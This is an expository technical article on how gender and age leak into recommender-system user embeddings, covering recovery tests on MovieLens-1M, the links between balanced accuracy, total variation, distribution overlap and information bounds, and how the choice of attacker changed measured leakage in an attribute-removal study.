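# Measuring attribute leakage in learned user representations: balanced accuracy, regression error and distribution overlap

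## How a sensitive attribute ends up in a user representation, and how recovery is tested

A recommender system is software that chooses films, songs or products for each user, mostly based on what that user and others have picked before. Many recommenders condense these past choices into a short list of numbers for each user, called a user representation or user embedding, and compute their suggestions from it. A sensitive attribute is a property of the user, such as gender or age, that the designers do not intend the representation to reveal. The representation often reveals it anyway, even when nobody gave the system that information. Attribute leakage is how much better someone can predict a sensitive attribute with the representation than without it.

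Leakage matters more when a representation has many uses. *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes user representations trained at the Chinese payment platform Alipay on the payment and app records of up to two billion people, for use in recommendation, advertising and risk control. Companies also pass such vectors to outside service providers, as *Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) notes. A classifier can often recover sensitive attributes from these vectors, though many people assume they are safe because a human cannot read anything from several hundred decimals.

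### From a viewing history to a vector

*Variational Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering* (Liang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a recommender called MultVAE. Its input for each user is a row of zeros and ones, with a one for every film the user has watched or song the user has played. For the largest film catalogue in the paper's experiments, the row has 20,108 entries. In a typical configuration, a neural network called the encoder reduces the row to 600 numbers and then to 200. Those 200 numbers are the user representation. A second network, the decoder, expands them into one score per film and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The system then ranks the films by score.

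The encoder in fact outputs a mean and a spread for each of the 200 numbers. During training the model draws the vector z at random from the bell curves that these define, and in use it simply takes the means. For each user, training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

Σᵢ xᵢ log πᵢ(z) − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I))

Here xᵢ is 1 if the user watched film i, and πᵢ(z) is the probability that the decoder gives to that film. The first term grows as the decoder gives more probability to films the user watched. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, giving more to one film leaves less for the others. The second term, weighted by β, penalises the encoder when its distribution q is far from a standard normal distribution, and neither term includes gender or age.

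Sensitive attributes enter a user representation through compression. Two hundred numbers cannot easily store which of 20,108 films a user has seen, so training favours summaries that improve many predictions at once. If the men and women in the data tend to watch different films, a number that varies with gender is one such summary.

Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, put this intuition into information theory. Let v be the outcome to predict, say whether a user watches a given film, v̂ the recommender's prediction of it, p the user's vector and d the attribute. H[v] is the uncertainty about v, H[v|d] the uncertainty that remains once d is known, and I(a; b) the amount of information that a and b share, which is zero if they are independent. They prove two statements:

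- If I(v; v̂) > H[v|d], then I(v̂; d) > 0.
- I(p; d) ≥ I(v̂; d).

The second claim is solid and useful. Once training has fixed the film vectors, the system computes v̂ from p alone. That computation cannot add information about d, so the vector reveals at least as much about gender as the recommendations do. The first claim has a premise that is hard to satisfy. Because H[v|d] equals H[v] − I(v; d), the information the prediction gives about v, plus the information the attribute gives about v, must exceed the uncertainty in v. Gender says only a little about whether a person will watch a particular film, so the predictions would have to be almost perfect. Real predictions are far less accurate. In the experiments of Resheff and colleagues, the film a user watched last appeared among the top ten recommendations for about 3% of users. Their corollary that leakage occurs in "any meaningful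 recommendation system" therefore goes further than the proof, and one has to measure how much a given vector leaks.

### MovieLens-1M

Studies of leakage in recommenders often use GroupLens' *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003), usually written MovieLens-1M. GroupLens is a research group at the University of Minnesota that runs a film recommendation site. The dataset contains 1,000,209 ratings, from one to five stars, by 6,040 people who joined the site in 2000 and each rated at least 20 films. There are 4,331 men and 1,709 women, so always guessing "male" is correct for 71.7% of them.

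MovieLens-1M users chose their age from seven ranges: under 18, 18–24, 25–34, 35–44, 45–49, 50–55, and 56 or over. The largest group, 25–34, contains 34.7% of users. The file stores each range as its lower end, except that 1 stands for under 18. The data contain no exact ages, so an error "in years" is measured against these codes unless the researcher replaces them. Users gave the information voluntarily and GroupLens did not check it, so some of an attacker's apparent mistakes may be due to wrong labels.

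### The recovery test

To find out whether a representation leaks, researchers try to recover the attribute from it. The procedure has five steps.

1. Train the recommender as usual and then freeze it, so that nothing that follows can alter the vectors.
2. Take users whose gender or age is on record and compute the vector of each.
3. Set some of these users aside. On the rest, train an attacker, a separate model that receives a vector and predicts the attribute.
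4. Have the attacker predict the attribute of the users set aside, and score the predictions against the truth.
5. Compare that score with the score of a guess that ignores the vector.

In the fourth step, the attacker must be tested on new users because a flexible model can memorise its training vectors and their labels. If tested on the same users, it would score well even if the vectors were pure noise. Testing on new users is easy with MultVAE because its encoder produces a vector from any history in a single pass, even for a user who was not in its training data.

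Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022), in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, ran the test on MultVAE. They divided the users of MovieLens-1M into five parts, used three for training, one for tuning and one for testing, then rotated the parts and averaged the results. Their attacker, a small neural network, predicted gender from the user vector with a balanced accuracy of 0.707, compared with 0.5 for guessing without the vector. On data from 19,972 music listeners, it reached 0.717.

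Engineers use the same procedure to show that a representation is good. Dou and colleagues judge theirs partly by freezing the encoder and fitting a linear classifier to its output, on 50 classification tasks with half a million users each. A leakage test differs only in the label, which is a sensitive attribute. In both cases the result also depends on the classifier, and a weak one can miss information that a stronger one would find.

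Studies report the outcome in three ways:

- Balanced accuracy is the average, over the classes, of the share of each class that the attacker predicts correctly; its chance level is 1 divided by the number of classes, hence 0.5 for two genders.
- For age as a number, the attacker is a regressor, and its mean absolute error is the average distance in years between predicted and true age, which one compares with the error from predicting the same value, the mean or median, for everyone.
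- Group overlap is the extent to which the vectors of two groups, or the attacker's scores for them, occupy the same region, judged by eye in a plot or computed as the area that two density curves share.

The three have a common root in how far the distributions of vectors differ between groups, and exact formulas connect some of them.

### Removing an attribute during training

Attribute removal means changing a representation to make a sensitive attribute harder to predict; papers also call it unlearning or debiasing. One widely used method adds a training adversary, a second predictor trained alongside the recommender to predict the attribute from the user's vector. Training adjusts the adversary to predict gender better, while adjusting the vector to make that prediction worse and keep recommendations good. Gradient reversal does both in one pass. A neural network learns by computing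 the gradient of its error and moving each parameter in the opposite direction. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), Ganin and Lempitsky placed a layer between the representation and the adversary that passes values forward unchanged and multiplies the returning gradient by −λ. They wanted features that look alike whichever of two data sources they come from, an aim that *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) sets out at greater length; for attribute removal, men and women take the place of the two sources. In a recommender, each step then changes the user's vector p to p − α[∂L_rec/∂p − λ ∂L_attr/∂p], where α is the step size, L_rec the recommendation error and L_attr the adversary's error. With λ at 0 this is ordinary training, and a larger λ gives more weight to removing the attribute. The recovery test uses a separate attacker, trained from scratch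 after the vectors are final. As Ganhör and colleagues raised λ on MovieLens-1M, the adversary's balanced accuracy fell close to 0.5, while new attackers consistently scored higher.

### From ratings to vectors, 2012 to 2018

The first studies inferred attributes directly from ratings. *BlurMe* (Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis, 2012) showed that a recommender could infer a user's gender from ratings alone if a relatively small number of other users had disclosed their gender. According to *BlurM(or)e* (Strucks, Slokom and Larson, 2019), the original study's logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, was right for 80.2% of users on MovieLens-1M and had an AUC of 0.85. (AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random member of one class above a random member of the other.) Strucks and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 76% and 0.81. Accuracy rose to 81% when they rescaled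 the ratings to lie between 0 and 1, a preprocessing choice that the original paper had not specified.

Weinsberg and colleagues also tried to hide gender by adding ratings typical of the opposite sex to each profile. With 10% extra ratings, the accuracy of gender prediction fell from 80.2% to 2.5%. Strucks and colleagues pointed out that anyone who knows about the added ratings can reverse every prediction and be right 97.5% of the time. Accuracy far below chance on a two-class attribute is therefore also evidence of leakage.

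The same research team later used matrix factorization, which gives each user and each film a short vector and predicts ratings from the product of the two. In *Recommending with an Agenda*, Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013) added a term to each film for how differently men and women rate it, and used the resulting model to choose which films to ask a new user about. With ten questions, their method beat other ways of inferring private attributes by 3 to 20%, depending on the dataset. But they used disclosed genders to train the factorization, so they could not determine whether a recommender that never received anyone's gender would still store it.

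Resheff and colleagues took up that question in 2018. They trained a common recommender, Bayesian Personalized Ranking, on MovieLens-1M without demographic data and then had a classifier predict gender and age group from the user vectors. They repeated this with a training adversary at several strengths. The figures are plain accuracy in per cent:

| Length of vector | Gender, no adversary | Gender, λ = 0.1 | Gender, λ = 1 | Age group, no adversary | Age group, λ = 0.1 | Age group, λ = 1 |
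|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.0 | 71.3 | 71.7 | 41.3 | 34.3 | 34.5 |
| 20 | 77.6 | 71.5 | 72.3 | 44.2 | 34.0 | 35.7 |
| 50 | 77.8 | 72.2 | 86.0 | 44.9 | 34.6 | 70.3 |
| Always guessing the largest group | 71.7 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 34.7 | 34.7 | 34.7 |

The vectors leaked gender and age group, and longer vectors leaked more. Predictions from the vectors beat a guess that ignores them by a modest six points or so for gender and by about ten for age group. An adversary with λ = 0.1 brought nearly every score back to the level of the guess. For vectors of length 10, it made recommendations only slightly worse, with the held-out film in the top ten for 2.88% of users instead of 3.05%.

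In the table, leakage at length 50 and λ = 1 is much worse with the adversary than without one. Resheff and colleagues suspect that the learning rate was too high and training diverged. The plain accuracy of 71.7% in the table is what an attacker gets by labeling every user male, so a score at that level does not establish that the vectors of men and women have become alike.

They left open how much the recommendations themselves reveal. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) infers gender and age group from recommendation lists on MovieLens-1M, with accuracies of up to 76.4% and 46.5% respectively, close to what Resheff and colleagues got from vectors. Because the recommenders differ, comparing these results does not show whether lists or vectors reveal more. Within any one system, though, the second inequality implies that a list computed from the vector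 cannot reveal more than the vector does.

### Eyes, voices, keystrokes and footsteps

The problem is current and also affects systems other than recommenders. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues, August 2026) tests systems that recognise a person by eye movements, voice, typing and touch, or gait. Like recommenders, these systems turn each user into a vector, but they do so in order to place two recordings of the same person close together. The study covers 11 models and 9 datasets, and for each combination it reports the accuracy of the strongest of several attackers.

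Voice leaked the most information about gender, with accuracies of 86.1% and 94.8% for the two models tested. Accuracies for typing and touch ranged from 61.3% to 69.1%. The choice of model mattered as much as the kind of signal. On the same eye recordings, accuracy was 77.8% with one model's vectors and 57.6% with another's.

Khan and colleagues compare all these figures with 50%, which is too low a baseline when one gender is in the majority. Their typing dataset, KeyRecs, has 60 men and 39 women, so always answering "male" is right about 61% of the time. The best result on it, 69.1%, is 8 points above that baseline rather than 19. On the smallest eye-movement dataset, with 55 men and 41 women, one model's 56.9% is no better than always answering "male". On a gait dataset of 53 people, two of the five models scored only 50.2% and 50.6%, although the paper concludes that every model tested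 leaks gender above chance. A third model's vectors revealed gender 70.4% of the time on the same dataset.

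## How group overlap, the best possible guess and prediction error are related

An attacker's score depends on how much two groups' vectors differ and on how well the attacker uses that difference. To separate these effects, suppose an attacker knew the exact distribution of vectors in each group. Its score would then depend only on the vectors, and we could calculate it.

### The best possible guess between two groups

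Let p₁(z) be the density of the vector z among women and p₀(z) its density among men. Any attacker that predicts gender from z splits the space of vectors into a region A, where it predicts "woman", and the rest, where it predicts "man". It is right about the share P₁(A) of women and the share 1 − P₀(A) of men. Its balanced accuracy (BAcc) is the average of the two:

BAcc = ½[P₁(A) + 1 − P₀(A)] = ½ + ½[P₁(A) − P₀(A)]

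The attacker can therefore beat 50% only by finding a region where women's vectors fall more often than men's. The largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one region is their total variation distance, TV. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Putting the largest difference into the formula gives

best BAcc = (1 + TV)/2

The region that achieves this contains every z where p₁(z) > p₀(z). Adding any other point would bring in a larger share of the men than of the women, and removing a point from the region would lose a larger share of the women than of the men. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) gives both the formula and this rule for the optimal attacker, and *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) gives the same formula.

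Overlap follows from the same picture. Draw the two densities as curves, each with an area of 1 beneath it. The part of the women's area that lies above the men's curve is TV. What remains of the women's area lies under both curves, and this shared area is the overlap coefficient, OVL. In symbols, OVL is the integral of the smaller of the two densities, and *A Bayesian framework for multivariate differential analysis* gives the relation OVL = 1 − TV. Combined with the formula for the best attacker, it becomes

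OVL = 2(1 − best BAcc)

For example, the attacker that Ganhör and colleagues trained on MultVAE's vectors reached a balanced accuracy of 0.707. The best possible attacker does at least as well. Apart from sampling error in the score, the distributions of men's and women's vectors in MovieLens-1M therefore have a total variation distance of at least 0.41 and overlap by at most 59%.

Group sizes do not appear in any of these formulas. In *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019) give this as a reason to measure an attacker by its "inference advantage", |P₁(A) − P₀(A)|, instead of its plain error rate. The advantage equals |2·BAcc − 1|, so balanced accuracies of 30% and 70% give the same advantage.

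TV matters for fairness as well as privacy. Suppose a bank buys the vectors and uses them to approve loans. The vectors it approves form a region A, so its approval rates for men and women can differ by at most TV. Research on fair representations, which tries to produce vectors that nobody can use to treat groups differently, relies on this limit. Jovanović and colleagues write the limit on the gap in any later decision as 2·(best BAcc) − 1 and trace it to papers from 2015 onwards.

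With k classes, the best balanced accuracy is 1/k times the integral of the largest of the k class densities at each point. For two classes this is again (1 + TV)/2. For the seven age ranges of MovieLens-1M, the overlap between any single pair of classes does not determine the best balanced accuracy.

### Two normal distributions

The relation is easiest to see with one number per user. Let that number follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in both groups, with mean 0 for men and mean d for women. The curves cross halfway, at d/2, so the best attacker predicts "woman" above that point. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A woman's number exceeds d/2 with probability Φ(d/2), and a man's number falls below it with the same probability. Hence

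best BAcc = Φ(d/2) and OVL = 2Φ(−d/2)

A best balanced accuracy of 70% requires d/2 = 0.524, so the means are about 1.05 standard deviations apart, and the overlap is 2(1 − 0.7) = 60%. An attacker would classify seven in ten people from each group correctly, although many readers who saw that much overlap would conclude that the groups are hard to tell apart.

Del Giudice (2022), in *Measuring Sex Differences and Similarities*, lists these formulas along with one for the AUC, Φ(d/√2). They give the following values:

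| Difference in means, d | Best balanced accuracy | Overlap (OVL) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.0% | 96.0% | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 80.3% | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 65.5% | 68.9% | 0.71 |
| 1.05 | 70.0% | 60.0% | 0.77 |
| 1.63 (adult height of men and women) | 79.2% | 41.5% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 31.7% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 93.3% | 13.4% | 0.98 |

Some authors divide the shared area by the total area the two curves cover together, a measure Del Giudice lists as a separate index. For d = 1.05 this gives 43% instead of 60%, so a reported overlap is hard to interpret without its definition.

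The relation between TV, OVL and balanced accuracy holds for any pair of distributions, but the formulas in d assume normal distributions with equal variances. For example, if two normal distributions have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 2, d is 0 and the formula Φ(d/2) gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. But an attacker that assigns everyone further than 1.36 from the mean to the wider group reaches 66%. Equal averages are therefore poor evidence that two groups have the same distribution of vectors.

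### Compression can hide a difference but never create one

Researchers usually plot two dimensions of the vector z, compare one coordinate at a time, or draw the densities of an attacker's scores, rather than examine overlap in the full vector. Each of these simplifications replaces z with a function of it, g(z). By the data-processing inequality, this can raise the overlap or leave it unchanged, but never lower it.

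An attacker that holds z can compute g(z) and then do whatever an attacker that holds only g(z) would do. The best attacker on z is therefore at least as good as the best attacker on g(z), so applying g cannot raise TV or lower OVL. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, quote a more general version from Liese and Vajda. It covers random processing, such as added noise, and the family of measures called f-divergences, which includes TV.

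For recommendation lists computed from the vector, the rule extends to overlap what Resheff and colleagues proved for information.

Applying g leaves the overlap unchanged if g can be undone or if the ratio p₁(z)/p₀(z) can be recovered from g(z), because the best attacker uses only that ratio. The ratio is a single number, so one well-chosen score can contain everything a 200-number vector reveals about gender. A real attacker's scores only approximate this ratio, so their densities overlap at least as much as those of the vectors.

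All this applies to the best possible attacker. A particular attacker can easily improve after the data is processed, as the classifier of Strucks and colleagues did when they rescaled the ratings. Rescaling added no information about gender, but it made the existing information easier for logistic regression to use.

### One hundred small differences

Overlap in single coordinates can be badly misleading. Suppose a vector has 100 independent coordinates, each normal with variance 1, and the means for men and women differ by d = 0.1 in every one. The two groups' distributions then overlap by 96% in each coordinate, and an attacker that sees only one coordinate is right 52% of the time. In a density plot of any single coordinate, the two curves would be almost indistinguishable.

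An attacker with the whole vector can add up its 100 coordinates. The group means of the sum differ by 100 × 0.1 = 10. The standard deviation of the sum is only √100 = 10, because the coordinates' independent fluctuations partly cancel. The means are therefore one standard deviation apart, and a threshold midway between them gives a balanced accuracy of Φ(0.5) ≈ 69%. No other rule does better, because for these distributions the density ratio p₁/p₀ depends only on the sum. The two groups' distributions overlap by 62% on the full vector, compared with 96% on each coordinate.

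With n such coordinates, the separation is d√n. The best possible guess would reach a balanced accuracy of 76% from a vector of 200 numbers, the length MultVAE uses, and 84% from a vector of 400.

The coordinates of real representations are usually correlated, so the general measure of separation is the Mahalanobis distance, D = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where δ is the vector of differences in means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together within a group. *A numerical approximation method for the Fisher-Rao distance between multivariate normal distributions* (2023) notes that any f-divergence between two normal distributions with the same covariance equals that between two one-dimensional normals with variance 1 and means D apart. The formulas for one number per user therefore still apply with D in place of d.

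Correlation between coordinates can lower or raise the best balanced accuracy. If every pair among the 100 coordinates has a correlation of 0.1, the fluctuations no longer cancel well, D drops from 1 to 0.30 and the best balanced accuracy drops from 69% to 56%. An example where correlation raises it is two coordinates with a correlation of 0.9, where men and women differ by 0.5 in the first and not at all in the second. The first alone allows a balanced accuracy of at most 60%. The groups overlap completely in the second, so it is useless alone, but it tracks the random fluctuation in the first. An attacker can use it to subtract most of that fluctuation and reach 72%. Checking coordinates one by one and discarding those that look harmless would miss this extra leakage.

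Data from personality questionnaires fit the theory well. Cho, Chen and Wallraven (2026), in *Self-reported binary gender prediction from personality traits*, analysed the answers of 44,324 people on 15 traits. The largest difference between men and women on any one trait was d = 0.786, which would allow a balanced accuracy of about 65%. All 15 traits together gave D = 1.108. If the traits were normally distributed with equal covariance in both groups, this would imply a best balanced accuracy of 71% and an AUC of 0.78. Five types of classifier, tested on people not used in training, reached AUCs of 0.789 to 0.798 and plain accuracies of 72% to 73%. On a second questionnaire with five traits, D was 0.684, which implies an AUC of 0.69, and the classifiers reached AUCs of 0.678 to 0.684.

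### Attributes that are numbers

Age is a number, so there are no two groups to compare, and we start instead with the spread of ages among users with the same vector. If everyone with vector z were 34, an attacker could predict age from z without error, but if their ages ranged from 20 to 60, even the best possible attacker would often be wrong.

Which prediction is best depends on the error measure. For squared error it is the mean age of the users with that vector, and the error that remains is the variance of age among them. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, accordingly give the lowest possible squared error as E[Var(A|Z)], the average of this variance over all vectors, where A is the attribute and Z the representation. The total variance of age splits exactly in two:

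Var(A) = E[Var(A|Z)] + Var(E[A|Z])

Predicting the overall mean for everyone gives a mean squared error of Var(A). The second term on the right is therefore the largest reduction in that error that any predictor can achieve using the vector.

For absolute error, the best prediction is the median age of the users with vector z. If the prediction is below the median, more than half of these users are older than it, so raising it brings it closer to most of their ages. Lowering a prediction that is above the median does the same. The lowest possible mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between users' ages and the median age for their vector. The baseline for comparison is a constant prediction of the overall median age.

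The argument behind the data-processing rule also applies to regression, so compression cannot lower the lowest possible error. However, a vector can leak information about age without helping even the best possible regressor, whereas with two groups a best balanced accuracy of exactly 50% means that TV is 0 and the distributions are identical. Suppose half the users have vector a and are all exactly 40, while the other half have vector b and are either 20 or 60 with equal probability. For either vector, 40 is the mean and also a median, so the best regressor predicts 40 for everyone. Its MAE is 10 years, the same as without the vector, even though the vector reveals with certainty whether a user is 40.

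Regression error also falls only slightly when leakage is moderate. If age and an attacker's score are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the lowest possible MAE is √(1 − ρ²) times the baseline. At a correlation of 0.5, the lowest possible MAE is only 13% below the baseline.

### Leakage in bits

Balanced accuracy and error in years are on different scales. Information theory offers a common unit, the bit, which is the amount one learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The uncertainty of a question whose answers have probabilities p and 1 − p is

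H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 as either answer becomes certain.

Suppose men and women are equally common, so that gender holds 1 bit of uncertainty and an attacker's error rate is 1 − BAcc. Once the attacker has made its prediction, the only open question is whether the prediction is right, and the uncertainty about that is at most H(BAcc). The prediction has therefore supplied at least 1 − H(BAcc) bits. Because the attacker computed it from the vector, the vector contains at least as much:

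I(A; Z) ≥ 1 − H(BAcc)

At a balanced accuracy of 70%, this bound is 0.12 bits. It is the two-class case of Fano's inequality. *Bayesian Error Based Sequences of Mutual Information Bounds* (2014) writes the inequality for M classes as I ≥ H(A) − [H(Pₑ) + Pₑ log(M − 1)], where Pₑ is the plain error rate. This general form also handles groups of unequal size. In MovieLens-1M, 28.3% of users are women, so the entropy of gender is 0.86 bits. The best gender classifier that Resheff and colleagues trained without an adversary was right for 77.8% of users, which implies at least 0.10 bits of information about gender. Guessing "male" for everyone gives a bound of exactly 0, as expected.

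The best possible attacker's balanced accuracy also sets an upper limit on the information. *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) shows that the smallest error rate for two classes is at most half the remaining uncertainty. For groups of equal size, this rearranges to I ≤ 2·(best BAcc) − 1, where the right-hand side equals TV. A best balanced accuracy of 70% places the information between 0.12 and 0.40 bits. For the two normal distributions with d = 1.05, the information is about 0.17 bits.

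For age, the starting uncertainty is the differential entropy h(age), which plays the role of H for continuous quantities and grows with the spread of ages. After a prediction, what remains uncertain is the error. Among all errors with a given average size, those that follow a Laplace distribution (a sharp peak with long tails on both sides) are the most uncertain, with an entropy of log₂(2e·MAE). Subtracting the largest possible remainder gives

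I(A; Z) ≥ h(age) − log₂(2e·MAE)

*Lossy Compression of Exponential and Laplacian Sources using Expansion Coding* (2013) derives the bound in these steps. The bound is one of a family called Shannon lower bounds, which relate the storage a signal needs to its information content and the error one will accept (*A lower bound on the differential entropy of log-concave random vectors*, 2017). In this sense, a user vector is compressed data that includes information about age.

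If ages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12 years, their entropy is 5.63 bits, and predicting the median for everyone gives an MAE of 9.6 years. If an attacker gets the MAE down to 7 years, the vector contains at least 5.63 − 5.25 = 0.38 bits about age. The true amount would be 0.45 bits if age and the attacker's prediction were jointly normal and the prediction captured all the information about age in the vector.

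This bound is uninformative when the attacker barely improves on the baseline. In the example, it stays below zero until the MAE falls under about 9.1 years, so it shows no leakage for a gain of half a year or less. Such a gain is still evidence of leakage if it holds up on new users, since no prediction that ignores the vector can beat the median. The formula also needs ages on a continuous scale, so Fano's inequality is the right choice for MovieLens-1M's seven age ranges.

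### A failed attack sets no upper limit

Nobody has the best possible attacker. Finding it would require the densities p₁ and p₀, and Jovanović and colleagues note that approximating either the optimal attacker or TV accurately is hard. What a study has is a trained attacker, which does at most as well as the best one. Its balanced accuracy, if at or above 50%, therefore limits the true quantities from one side only:

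- TV is at least 2·BAcc − 1.
- Overlap is at most 2(1 − BAcc).
- With groups of equal size, the information is at least 1 − H(BAcc).

These bounds are informative when an attacker's balanced accuracy is 70%. At 50% they become TV ≥ 0, overlap ≤ 100% and information ≥ 0, which hold for every representation, including one that stores gender explicitly. The upper limit on information does not help, because it applies only to the best possible attacker.

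A trained attacker can score close to chance even when the best possible attacker scores 100%. Suppose an encoder gives each user one of a million equally common codes. All users with the same code have the same gender, and half the codes are assigned to men and half to women at random. The code determines gender, so TV is 1 and the best balanced accuracy is 100%. But training on 1,000 users reveals the gender for at most 1,000 codes. The attacker will have to guess for at least 99.9% of new users, and its balanced accuracy will be about 50.05%.

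Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, prove a general version. For any method of training an attacker on n users, there is a distribution of users for which the average gap between TV and the attacker's advantage is at least (1 − 1/I)ⁿ. Here I measures how much the representation retains about its input, and it equals N − 1 for N equally common codes. For a million codes and 1,000 users, the formula gives a gap of 0.999, in line with the example. This is a worst case. The vectors of real recommenders are far more regular, with similar users close together, but this regularity is an assumption about the data that a low score does not confirm.

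The example also shows why TV must refer to the population that new users come from. If each of the 6,040 people in MovieLens-1M has a distinct vector, a lookup table separates the men from the women perfectly, and TV among those people is trivially 1. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in face recognition, where a vector has to identify its owner. Anyone who can recognise a person from the vector and already knows that person's gender needs no classifier. *TEMPER* therefore defines leakage by the strongest attacker's success on people the attacker has not seen.

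An attack can also fail in practice on representations that leak. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied vectors computed from chest X-rays, which hospitals might share so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. They applied LEACE, a method that makes the average vector the same for patients with and without a tube. An attack on the resulting vectors did worse than a guess from the diagnosis alone, yet an attacker could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The overall AUC also compares patients with different diagnoses, and if the attack ranks those pairs badly enough, the overall AUC can hide leakage within each diagnosis. He and colleagues conclude that an AUC above their reference level means the vectors leak, but one at or below it does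 not rule leakage out.

This one-sidedness matters especially for removal methods, because many of them work by defeating a particular attacker. Öztürk and colleagues warn that the classifier used in training can be at chance while one trained afterwards still predicts the attribute. Ganhör and colleagues saw the same thing on MovieLens-1M. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), which studies vectors that language models compute from clinical text, likewise treats a classifier's accuracy as a sign of extractable information, but not as a guarantee against stronger attackers.

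Trying more attackers helps because the highest score gives the tightest lower limit on leakage, provided the researcher allows for the possibility that the highest score is partly due to luck. An upper limit needs an argument that covers every possible attacker. Even then, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) caution in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* that upper limits estimated from the training data can be too low for new users.

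## How the choice of attacker changes the measured leakage

A leakage score depends on the attacker as well as on the vectors. In one study of attribute removal, two attackers led to opposite conclusions about leakage from the same vectors.

### One set of vectors, two opposite scores

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Making Users Indistinguishable*, set out to remove gender from recommenders that were already trained. They assumed that the viewing histories were no longer available, only the table of user vectors and each user's gender. Their method edits the table directly by minimising a loss with two parts:

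L(θ) = ℓ(θ) + α‖θ − θ*‖²

Here θ stands for the edited vectors and θ* for the originals. The second part keeps the two close, so that recommendations stay good. The first part, ℓ, is meant to make men and women hard to tell apart, and Li and colleagues tried two versions of it:

- U2U-R (user-to-user) adds up the squared distances between the vectors of every man and every woman.
- D2D-R (distribution-to-distribution) compares the two groups as wholes, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy. This measure is small when a man's vector is, on average, as similar to a woman's as two men's or two women's vectors are to each other.

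They applied both to two recommenders, NMF and LightGCN, on three datasets, with vectors of 16 numbers. They then trained two attackers, a small neural network and XGBoost, on a random 10% of users. XGBoost builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The table gives the AUC they report for each attacker.

| Dataset and recommender | Neural network: original | U2U-R | D2D-R | Boosted trees: original | U2U-R | D2D-R |
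|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, NMF | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| MovieLens-100K, LightGCN | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| MovieLens-1M, NMF | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| MovieLens-1M, LightGCN | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Music listeners, NMF | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.68 | >0.99 | 0.51 |
| Music listeners, LightGCN | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.66 | >0.99 | 0.51 |

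When the neural network is the only attacker, U2U-R appears to remove gender almost completely and to do slightly better than D2D-R in five of the six rows. But the boosted trees recover gender almost perfectly from the same vectors, far better than either attacker did before the removal.

The neural network's 0.50 is weaker evidence than an AUC of 0.50 would normally be, because the reported AUC appears to be balanced accuracy. For the original MovieLens-1M vectors from NMF, the network's reported precision, recall and accuracy match a test in which it classified 57 of 80 users of one gender and 71 of 91 of the other correctly. The average of those two shares is 0.746, the same as the reported AUC. The other original scores we can check this way, for boosted trees and for MovieLens-100K, match too. On the U2U-R vectors, the network put nearly everyone in one class, which always gives a balanced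 accuracy of about 0.50. Its underlying scores might still have ranked men and women correctly, in which case a true AUC would have been above 0.50.

The network probably failed because the differences between users' vectors were so small. Li and colleagues report that U2U-R squeezed each gender's vectors into a narrow spike near the original mean, as their histograms show. A network needs very large weights to tell nearly identical inputs apart. Their network's penalty on large weights was 10,000 times the software's default, and the paper does not mention rescaling the inputs. A decision tree only compares a coordinate with a cut-off, so it can separate 0.10001 from 0.10002 as easily as 1 from 2.

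### Did the removal write gender into the vectors?

The boosted trees predicted gender for users outside the training data, so the edited vectors must differ by gender. Li and colleagues suggest that the trees overfitted the mean of each spike in the training data and could then distinguish the spikes in the test data. But overfitting means learning chance patterns in the training data that do not hold for other users, so it cannot explain the trees' success on the test data.

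The removal probably created that difference, though it may have existed beforehand in a form that neither attacker could use. Applying one fixed function to every vector could not have raised the best possible score, but U2U-R changes each vector in a way that depends on the user's gender. It pulls each man's vector towards the women's average and each woman's vector towards the men's average, with a force proportional to the number of users of the opposite gender. MovieLens-1M has 4,331 men and only 1,709 women, so the women's vectors contract faster.

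We can also work out where this process would end. Setting the derivative of the U2U-R loss to zero gives, for a man i,

θᵢ = m_W + s(θᵢ* − m_W), with s = α/(2n_W + α)

where m_W is the women's final average and n_W the number of women. Every man ends up at the women's average plus a tiny fraction s of his original distance from it. For women the same formula holds with the genders exchanged. Because s is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the opposite group, the men's vectors have shrunk 2.5 times less than the women's, and the two groups have almost the same centre.

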